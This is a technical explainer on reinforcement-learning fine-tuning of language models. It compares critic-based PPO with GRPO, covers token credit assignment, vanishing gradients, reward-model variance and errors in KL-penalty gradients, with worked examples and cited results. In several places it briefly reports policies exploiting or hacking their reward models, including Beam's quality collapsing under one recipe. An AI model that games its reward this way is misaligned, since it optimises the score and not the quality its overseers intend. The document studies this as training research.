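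$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1} \approx \frac{400 - 123.5}{0.235} \approx 1{,}180.$$

If PPO bootstraps less, so that its alignment is 0.98 and its noise scale 200, the crossing moves to about 4,650.

Length enters through the noise scale. Without a critic or baseline, one response contributes $R\sum_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. Given the text so far, $s_t$ averages to zero, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated, and the average squared length of their sum is the sum of their average squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, then

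$$\text{variance} \le C H, \qquad \nu \le \frac{C H}{\|g\|^2} - 1,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. If $g$ doesn't shrink with length, the bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to $H$, and a response ten times as long may need a batch up to ten times as large. Preference scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1. If they can reach $M$ in absolute value, the bound on the variance becomes $CM^2H$.

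The bound doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline, so Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale directly in two simulated control tasks. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah, where it controls a running robot. On HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint after the start of training and lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

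A better baseline can also reduce the noise without a critic. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate baseline for each token. The lowest-variance baseline requires gradient lengths, which the paper approximates using the token probabilities from the forward pass. On reasoning tasks, training with this baseline and groups of four responses performed as well as training with groups of 32.

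### When GRPO catches up

Wei and colleagues ran 96 of their experiments on language models. For mathematics, they trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. For terminal agents, they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to complete tasks by running shell commands, in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Both methods used the same masked objective and the same number of responses per update. The table gives average test scores in percent.

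| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
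| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On math tasks, the best critic variant led by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped variant and tied with the other two. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

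The control tasks showed a similar pattern. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536. An earlier paper, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), found that critic-free methods trailed PPO on every control task except the short CartPole. However, its groups mixed unrelated episodes, which makes for a poor baseline, while Wei and colleagues grouped episodes with the same starting state.

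Critics save the most computation when the budget is small. On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even if all 50 were added to one run, PPO would use less than half of GRPO's computation. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation.

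Some of PPO's lead at small batches may come from seeing more prompts. PPO needs only one response per prompt, so at a batch size of 16 in mathematics it saw 16 problems while GRPO saw four. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show why this matters. If $W$ is the gradient variance among responses to one prompt, $P$ is the variance between prompts, and $m$ is the number of responses per prompt, the variance of the batch gradient is

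$$\frac{W}{B} + \frac{m\,P}{B}.$$

With 64 responses and equally good baselines, using 64 prompts gives $W/64 + P/64$, whereas using eight prompts gives $W/64 + P/8$.

Choi and colleagues also replace the critic with a linear model that predicts the average reward for a prompt from the policy's hidden states, which adds almost no computation. They sample two responses per prompt and compute each one's baseline from the other's hidden states, which keeps the gradient unbiased. The method beat DAPO on a mix of six kinds of checkable task, but it gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage.

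All the language-model rewards in the critic experiment were verifiable, based on a correct final answer in mathematics and hidden tests on the terminal tasks. With a preference model, GRPO could catch up at quite different batch sizes. The critics also saw information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer, which doesn't exist for most preference prompts. This extra information probably mattered little, since in mathematics a critic without it scored within 0.3 points of one with it on the test average.

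Wei and colleagues list other limits. They used one starting model per language task, didn't vary the critic's size, and used only the control tasks to measure how bias and noise explain the crossover. The two language tasks differ in much more than length, and the terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

### Making the critic reliable

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) argues that critics have a poor reputation largely because of how people train them. The researchers tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100 percent on them, but standard PPO collapsed. Limiting the change in each token's probability, instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, made training stable at $\lambda = 1$. Training became unstable again at $\lambda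 = 0.99$, where the critic's errors enter the advantage, so the researchers used that setting to test further changes.

The first change keeps the critic's estimates within the possible range of rewards. An ordinary linear output layer can predict a reward of 3 when the maximum is 1. Their critic passes the raw output $z$ through

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\Big),$$

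which turns a raw output of 3 into 0.90 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

The second change is to the critic's training target. Qi and colleagues train the critic on the observed reward and use $\lambda < 1$ only for the policy. Many programs also use $\lambda < 1$ to compute the critic's target, which then contains the critic's own earlier estimates. A critic trained this way learned to predict its target almost perfectly, but the policy's training remained unstable.

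They also stop dividing advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. When the policy has nearly mastered its training problems, the advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale advantages of ±0.01 back up to ±1, so the policy would keep making large updates based mostly on noise. Finally, they use length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha = 0.4$.

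On a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, the full method beat both an established critic method and Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. All methods used the same total number of responses. The full method also beat Dr. GRPO on one 30-billion-weight model and matched it on another. Wei and colleagues' PPO still divided advantages by the batch's standard deviation, so a better critic method might keep PPO ahead at larger batch sizes than they found.

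Qi and colleagues also ran a test closer to human preferences. A 4-billion-parameter model answered open-ended prompts, and another language model graded each answer against a rubric for that prompt. Their method learned faster than both alternatives, though Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Showing the rubric to the critic made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the policy.

This critic would be harder to use with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The method needs a known reward range, and Bradley–Terry scores don't have one. The critic would also have to learn the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which subtracting a group mean cancels. Qi and colleagues didn't test preference models, and they note that their comparisons leave out the computation and memory needed to train the critic.

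### How tokens get credit without a critic

GRPO works well even though it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, where they compared each token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the advantage. The shares of tokens that became more likely and less likely were about the same in successful responses as in failed ones.

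A token's probability also changes when the policy trains on other tokens. For a small step of size $\eta$ on $N$ tokens, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k} A_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle,$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$, $g_k$ is the gradient of its log-probability, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much two gradients overlap. In the final layer, two occurrences of the same token overlap by

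$$(1-p_j)(1-p_k)\,\langle h_j, h_k\rangle,$$

where $p$ is the probability the policy gave the token and $h$ is the vector representing the text before it. If both probabilities are 0.2, the first two factors multiply to 0.64. If both are 0.95, they multiply to 0.0025. Different tokens usually overlap very little, so the interaction is mostly between uncertain occurrences of the same token.

Suppose four of eight responses to a problem are correct, with advantages of +1, and four are wrong, with advantages of −1. A stock opening phrase that appears in all eight is pushed up four times and down four times, and these pushes cancel if they are equally strong. A useful step that appears in three correct responses and one wrong one gets a net push of +2, so its probability rises even in the wrong response.

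Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing GRPO with training only on correct responses. Training only on correct responses mainly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, while GRPO put more of its reinforcement on words central to the reasoning. They also estimated each token's value by generating continuations with and without it. On average, the tokens that GRPO made more likely had a higher estimated value than those it made less likely, in both correct and wrong responses. This gap widened with larger batches and more responses per prompt, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that GRPO catches up as batches grow.

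The cancellation fails if a program splits the responses to one prompt between different updates, as many do to save time. Cheng and colleagues kept each prompt's responses in the same update and balanced the numbers of correct and wrong responses in each update. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 45.0 percent for a 7-billion-weight model whose training had collapsed without these changes. It rose by 4.2 and 1.7 points for two smaller models. These experiments covered only mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

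Even when cancellation works, it depends on repetition across responses. If a false sentence appears in only one response, comparing that response with the others can't separate the sentence's effect on the score from that of everything else unique to it.

### Splitting a reward model's score over tokens

A preference reward model processes the whole response before it returns a score, so its internal calculations may show which tokens the score depends on. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation used to compute the score. If the score is 2 and the weights on three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the tokens get rewards of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

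When GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews, spreading the score by attention weights reached ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. With a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, an automatic judge preferred this method's answers to those of ordinary PPO 69 percent of the time. But spreading the score evenly over the tokens also did well. The average reward during dialogue training was 6.55 with attention weights, 6.44 with even spreading and 5.78 with the whole score at the end. On long film reviews, ordinary PPO often became unstable, while even spreading remained stable. Much of the benefit may come from giving the critic earlier rewards to learn from, rather than finding the important tokens.

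Chan and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same because the total reward doesn't change. The gradient can still be biased, because PPO credits a token only with rewards at its own position or later. In the example, the third token gets credit for 0.4, although a different third token might have changed the entire score.

*RED* (2024) avoids this problem by scoring every partial response with the reward model and giving each token the change in score. If the score is 0.2 for the prompt alone and then 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0 after the first, second and third tokens, the rewards are 0.3, −0.8 and 1.3. From any token onward, the rewards add up to the final score minus the score just before that token. That earlier score is a valid baseline, so the gradient is unbiased. In effect, the reward model serves as the critic in GAE with $\lambda = 1$. However, its scores for partial responses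 may be poor because it is usually trained only on complete ones.

Finer division can also amplify the reward model's errors. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that people judge sentences or whole claims, and that a preference score contains too little information to divide reliably among single tokens. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives and uses the resulting changes in the score to divide it among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

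Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference rewards for helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4o-mini preferred its answers to those of the attention method in 51.5 percent of comparisons and preferred the attention method's in 38.0 percent. The lead over SCAR was smaller. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes SCAR, which uses Shapley values from game theory to estimate each piece of text's average contribution to the score. GPT-4o-mini preferred SCAR's answers 43.1 percent of the time and called 8.8 percent ties, which leaves about 48 percent for the new method. Dividing the score only among tokens made early training less stable at high learning rates, but dividing it only among sentences did not. All the judges were models, and the new method's policy moved further from the reference policy than the alternatives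 did, so reward hacking could account for some of its higher reward.

Both the attention method and Chen and colleagues' method use only positive shares, so a false sentence in a high-scoring response still gets a positive reward, though perhaps a small one. *RED* can give that sentence a negative reward if the error lowers the reward model's score as soon as the sentence is added.

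## When all sampled responses score alike

RLOO and GRPO learn nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

If a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of eight responses contains no success with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92 percent. Enough extra samples would fix this. But the exact gradient, averaged over all possible responses, is also small, because rare successes contribute to it only in proportion to their probability. More samples would make the estimate of this gradient more precise, but would not make the gradient larger.

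### Why the expected gradient vanishes

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever its reward varies little under the policy. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\text{SD}^{2/3},$$

where $J$ is the expected reward for the prompt, $L$ is the response length, SD is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs depend on its weights. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even when every likely response is bad.

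The cause lies in the softmax function, which turns the network's raw output for each token (its logit) into a probability. At a given point in the response, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to token $v$'s logit is

$$p_v\,(Q_v - \bar Q),$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability, $Q_v$ is the expected reward if the policy writes it, and $\bar Q$ is the average of these expected rewards over all tokens. If the likely tokens all lead to about the same reward, the bracket is near zero for each of them. A rare token that leads to a much better response has a large bracket, but its tiny probability multiplies it.

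The proof divides responses into those whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the average and those further away. The nearer responses contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest have a total probability of at most $\text{SD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\text{SD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \text{SD}^{2/3}$ gives the theorem.

In the two-response example, if the policy picks the better response A with probability 0.001, the expected gradient is $0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.001$. Supervised training on a written copy of A raises A's log-probability directly, and its gradient is 0.999, about a thousand times larger.

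PPO has the same weakness, since its first update on each batch uses the ordinary policy gradient. Optimizers such as Adam don't help much because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with more varied rewards still outweigh the others.

### Brief supervised training as a remedy

Razin and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5 on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts started with low rewards that barely varied between responses. NarrativeQA, for example, requires the model to answer questions about a passage, but the pretrained model often continued the passage instead, so its responses all scored about equally badly. Rewards changed more during reinforcement learning for prompts whose rewards initially varied more, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with only 0.05 under supervised training.

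Poor sampling could also explain this result, because a policy may never write the rare good response. The researchers therefore built classification tasks small enough for them to compute the exact gradient. They trained networks to spread their probability over several labels and then made a label outside that set the only correct one. Even with exact gradients, the networks made little progress on these examples in a reasonable time under reinforcement learning, but they learned them quickly under supervised training.

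They also tried three common fixes on NarrativeQA: a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature (which flattens the token probabilities), and a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. The table gives each fix's best test reward across three settings.

| Training | Test reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.116 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.048 |
| Higher temperature | 0.118 |
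| Bonus for varied tokens | 0.113 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.544 |

Sampling more random responses doesn't help much because very few possible responses are good. Supervised training supplies good responses from outside the model's own samples, and it can be short. With 40 percent of the usual supervised steps and 1 percent of the labeled prompts, the final reward was 96 percent of what a full supervised phase achieved. This is probably one reason the standard RLHF recipe begins by imitating human-written answers. The models in these experiments were small, though, and none of the rewards came from human preferences.

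### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

When a reward model trained on preferences scores the responses, the spread of the scores depends on that model as well as on the policy. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. A model that gives the better response 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 ranks the pair as correctly as a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives the policy a much weaker signal.

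Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the average variance of the reward model's scores among the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Their proof shows that when this variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others.

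To test this, they trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion weights. They used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They relabeled UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and the dataset's. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. After scaling all the reward models to the same overall spread, they trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,300 prompts. The table shows five of the seven reward sources.

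| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM with half the prompts shrunk | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

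The shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, using one of the learned reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on that score directly. This lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

Across the six reward models, the early gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the initial variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the correlation between variance and gain was weaker in other settings. It was 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and 0.26 when that policy's supervised training had used UltraFeedback, which made the reward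 models more alike.

The rewards from each source were scaled to a total variance of about 1 over all prompts and responses, so ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its variation lay between responses to the same prompt. The rest lay between prompts, and the policy can't use it. A Bradley–Terry model's arbitrary constant for each prompt can increase the variation between prompts. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller policy, scaling rewards by their spread within prompts instead, they found similar trends.

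Scaling down ArmoRM's rewards also tests RLOO more than policy gradients in general, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would largely undo a factor of 0.001.

A reward model's accuracy still matters. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually stayed closer to the initial policy at the same true reward. In best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking of responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

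### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends mainly on responses that the policy is likely to produce. Suppose one reward model gives 1 to a good response A and 0 to everything else, and a second model does the same for another good response, B. For a policy that produces A 20 percent of the time and B 0.01 percent, the variance is 0.16 under the first model and 0.0001 under the second. A policy with these probabilities swapped would learn faster from the second model.

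Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward for three policies with about 1 billion weights, next to each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
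| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although the top two for Pythia were nearly tied. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate, so little of that gain carried over to the true reward. The results also depended on the algorithm, since with GRPO the four reward models gave the Llama 3.2 policy nearly equal gains, between 0.274 and 0.290. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model from a leaderboard alone, and should at least measure its reward variance and accuracy on responses from the policy being trained.

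### What normalization can repair

For right-or-wrong rewards, Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient of a prompt's success rate $p$ as

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-),$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. The bracket gives the direction of improvement. The factor in front is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, about 25 times smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaves a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is only five times smaller at 0.01 than at 0.5.

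Normalization partly compensates for a small true gradient. It can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal, because each reward minus the mean is then zero, whatever the trainer divides it by. Larger steps are also risky. Suk and Duan prove that if the step is too large for the strength of the signal, the success rate can fall at every update even though every update points in a useful direction. They consider this plausible for language models, since wrong answers tend to vary more than correct ones.

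Preference scores rarely tie exactly, but when they nearly tie, GRPO's advantages may be mostly noise. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If real quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between advantages and quality is 0.93. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.24, but the normalized advantages are just as large. Multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise in the same way, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues.

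*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) widens the spread more selectively. Its method adjusts the rewards to maximize their variance while keeping the group's average and without reversing its ranking. This moves the top scores to the maximum and the bottom scores to the minimum, with at most one value in between. On a scale from 0 to 1, four equally likely responses with scores of 0.58, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42 get adjusted scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

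Yang and colleagues report that their method trains significantly more efficiently than ordinary GRPO, and suggest that their result helps explain why simple right-or-wrong rewards work well. But in this example, a difference of 0.04 between the middle responses becomes the largest difference possible, while the top two tie. The method therefore relies on the reward model scoring small differences accurately.

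### Getting more contrast from the samples

Trainers can discard uniform groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO discards groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong. If 40 percent of groups are uniform, an ordinary batch of 64 groups contains about 38 useful ones, and getting 64 useful ones requires generating about 107. The average direction of the gradient stays the same, because the discarded groups contributed nothing, but the estimate is less noisy. Very hard prompts don't benefit much, since a prompt with a 1 percent success rate still produces only about one useful group in 13.

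Filtering out prompts before training avoids generating responses to them later. Reflection did this when training Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer. The team sampled 16 responses per question, discarded questions whose responses all got the same reward, and drew equally from five bands of average reward. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41 percent wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12 percent afterward. The filter was only one part of the recipe, so its own contribution is unknown. A fixed filter can remove prompts that would have become useful later. With 16 samples, it discards a prompt with a 1 percent success rate 85 percent of the time.

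Larger groups keep hard prompts in training. At a success rate of 1 percent, the share of uniform groups falls from 92 percent with eight responses to 53 percent with 64 and 8 percent with 256. But finding each success still takes about 100 responses on average, whatever the group size. Some trainers generate many responses and train only on a subset with widely spread rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of extra generation and leaves the variance over all possible responses unchanged.

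Hints, such as the first steps of a known solution added to the prompt, make success more likely. If a hint raises the success rate from 1 to 30 percent, the share of groups of eight responses that all score alike falls from 92 to 6 percent. However, the policy is learning to finish a solution that someone else started, and this skill has to carry over to the original prompt. Removing the hint from the training data would make the responses off-policy. Open-ended preference prompts also rarely have a known solution to take hints from.

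Supervised examples can make a rare behavior common enough to reinforce. Beam's initial policy rarely declined to answer, so Reflection first trained it on examples in which about two-thirds of the responses were refusals to guess. The team's model of GRPO training shows why this helps. If a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of responses, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

$$g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

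where $g$ is its average reward lead over the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. Raising the fraction from 1 to 10 percent makes this growth about nine times as fast.

### How Reflection chose Beam's preference reward

The same model predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within groups. Reflection fitted the one unknown constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in 318 post-training runs from measurements at the start. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward among several samples.

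For open-ended conversations, the team considered three kinds of output from a generative reward model. Pointwise scores, which rate each response separately, fell within about a quarter of the reward range in each group. Preference logits, the reward model's raw preference for one response over another, saturated and gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent differences in quality. Pairwise verdicts worked best. For these, the reward model compared each response with a fixed anchor response to the same prompt and chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which the trainer converted to a reward between 0 and 1.

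GRPO's normalization would rescale a narrow range of scores, so the narrow range alone can't explain why pointwise scores did worse. The judge's errors probably didn't shrink along with the differences in quality. Beam's reward also included a penalty for long answers, and a fixed penalty has four times as much relative weight when scores cover only a quarter of their range.

The anchor determines how hard it is to earn a reward. If it is too weak, the judge strongly favors every response, and all the responses in the group score alike. Easy anchors caused this problem from the start of training, and anchors from mid-sized models caused it by the end. The judge received the policy's response and the anchor in the same order within each group, so any preference for the first position affected all the responses alike and canceled when they were compared with each other.

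A fixed anchor also reduces the number of judgments needed. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 judgments, but comparing each response with one anchor takes 16, the same as pointwise scoring. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which covers image generation, uses pointwise rewards for policy training because the computation they require grows only in proportion to group size.

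Reflection's first recipe improved Beam briefly, but quality collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With the second recipe, Beam stopped improving early. With stronger judges, better anchors and penalties for the exploits, quality rose throughout training. Human raters preferred the final model to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.3 percent of comparisons, close to the 56.5 percent that Reflection's automated judge had predicted.

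The supervised starting point also affected the speed of learning. When the team rewrote the reasoning in the supervised examples to be shorter and less formulaic, the model started at the same quality but improved much faster under the same reinforcement-learning recipe.

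## The KL penalty and its wrongly computed gradients

A policy that exploits its reward model usually has to produce text that the starting model would rarely produce. The KL penalty discourages such text, and it also protects fluency and variety that the reward model may not measure. To apply the penalty, the optimizer needs the gradient of the KL divergence as well as the gradient of the reward.

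Widely used training code computes the gradient of the KL divergence incorrectly. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the error in the published GRPO pseudocode and in open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct. The code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens and then differentiates the estimate, which can give the wrong gradient even when the estimate is right on average.

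### Three estimates of the same number

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens the policy happens to write. For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

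$$K1 = -\log u, \qquad K2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad K3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

K1 averages to the divergence by definition, but it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives the token less probability than the reference does. K3 adds $u-1$ to K1, which averages to zero because $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$. The added term cancels much of the noise and keeps K3 nonnegative. K2 is also never negative, but it has some bias.

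Schulman tested the estimators K1, K2 and K3 on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value, while K2's and K3's were 1.4 times. With a divergence of 0.5, K2 was 25 percent too high on average and K3 was still unbiased. K3 therefore looked like the best choice, and GRPO uses it.

But the comparison covered only the estimators' values. An accurate value is enough for monitoring a run, or for the controller in early RLHF that raised $\beta$ when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence was below the target (RLHF Book, *Lecture 10*). Training requires an accurate gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that methods such as GRPO may use a KL loss drawn from the theory of estimating values, without regard to how it works as a loss.

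Trainers either subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT did, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. The software treats it as a constant in the reward, like the reward model's score, but differentiates it in the loss.

### The term that automatic differentiation misses

Let $k$ be any unbiased estimator of the divergence. Its average is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,k(y)$, and both factors depend on the weights. The product rule gives

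$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

The direct term comes from the change in the estimate for a fixed sample. The sampling term comes from the change in how likely the policy is to draw each sample. An ordinary reward has only a sampling term, because its value for a fixed sample doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

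Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so a KL estimate in the loss gives only the direct term of the gradient, while one in the reward gives only the sampling term. The choice of estimator determines whether either term is enough by itself.

For K1, the direct term is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero. The sampling term is therefore the whole gradient, and K1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss. For K3, the direct term is

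$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

the gradient of the divergence with its two arguments swapped. K2, the one estimator with a biased value, has the right gradient in the loss, since its derivative is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

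Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens. It picks A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.8$ and B with probability 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit $\theta$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The divergence is 0.193, and its true gradient is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times \log(0.8/0.2) = 0.222$. The gradient is positive, so the penalty should lower $\theta$ and bring the probability of A back toward 0.5.

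| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Gradient, in the loss | Gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Putting K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.300, which has the right sign but is too large. Putting it in the reward gives −0.078, which pushes the policy away from the reference. Putting it in both gives $0.300 - 0.078 = 0.222$, the true gradient.

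The sign is wrong because K3 is always positive and is larger for B, whose probability is further from the reference as a ratio. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore penalizes B more heavily, and B, which the policy already writes too rarely, becomes rarer still. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it raises B's reward. The error with K3 also reinforces itself. If B's probability has fallen to 0.01, the penalty on B is 45 and the gradient is −0.44.

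Replacing negative K1 values with zero causes a milder version of this problem. AlpacaFarm's code for preference training does this to reduce variance, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). In the example, the replacement removes B's bonus and reduces the gradient from 0.222 to 0.075.

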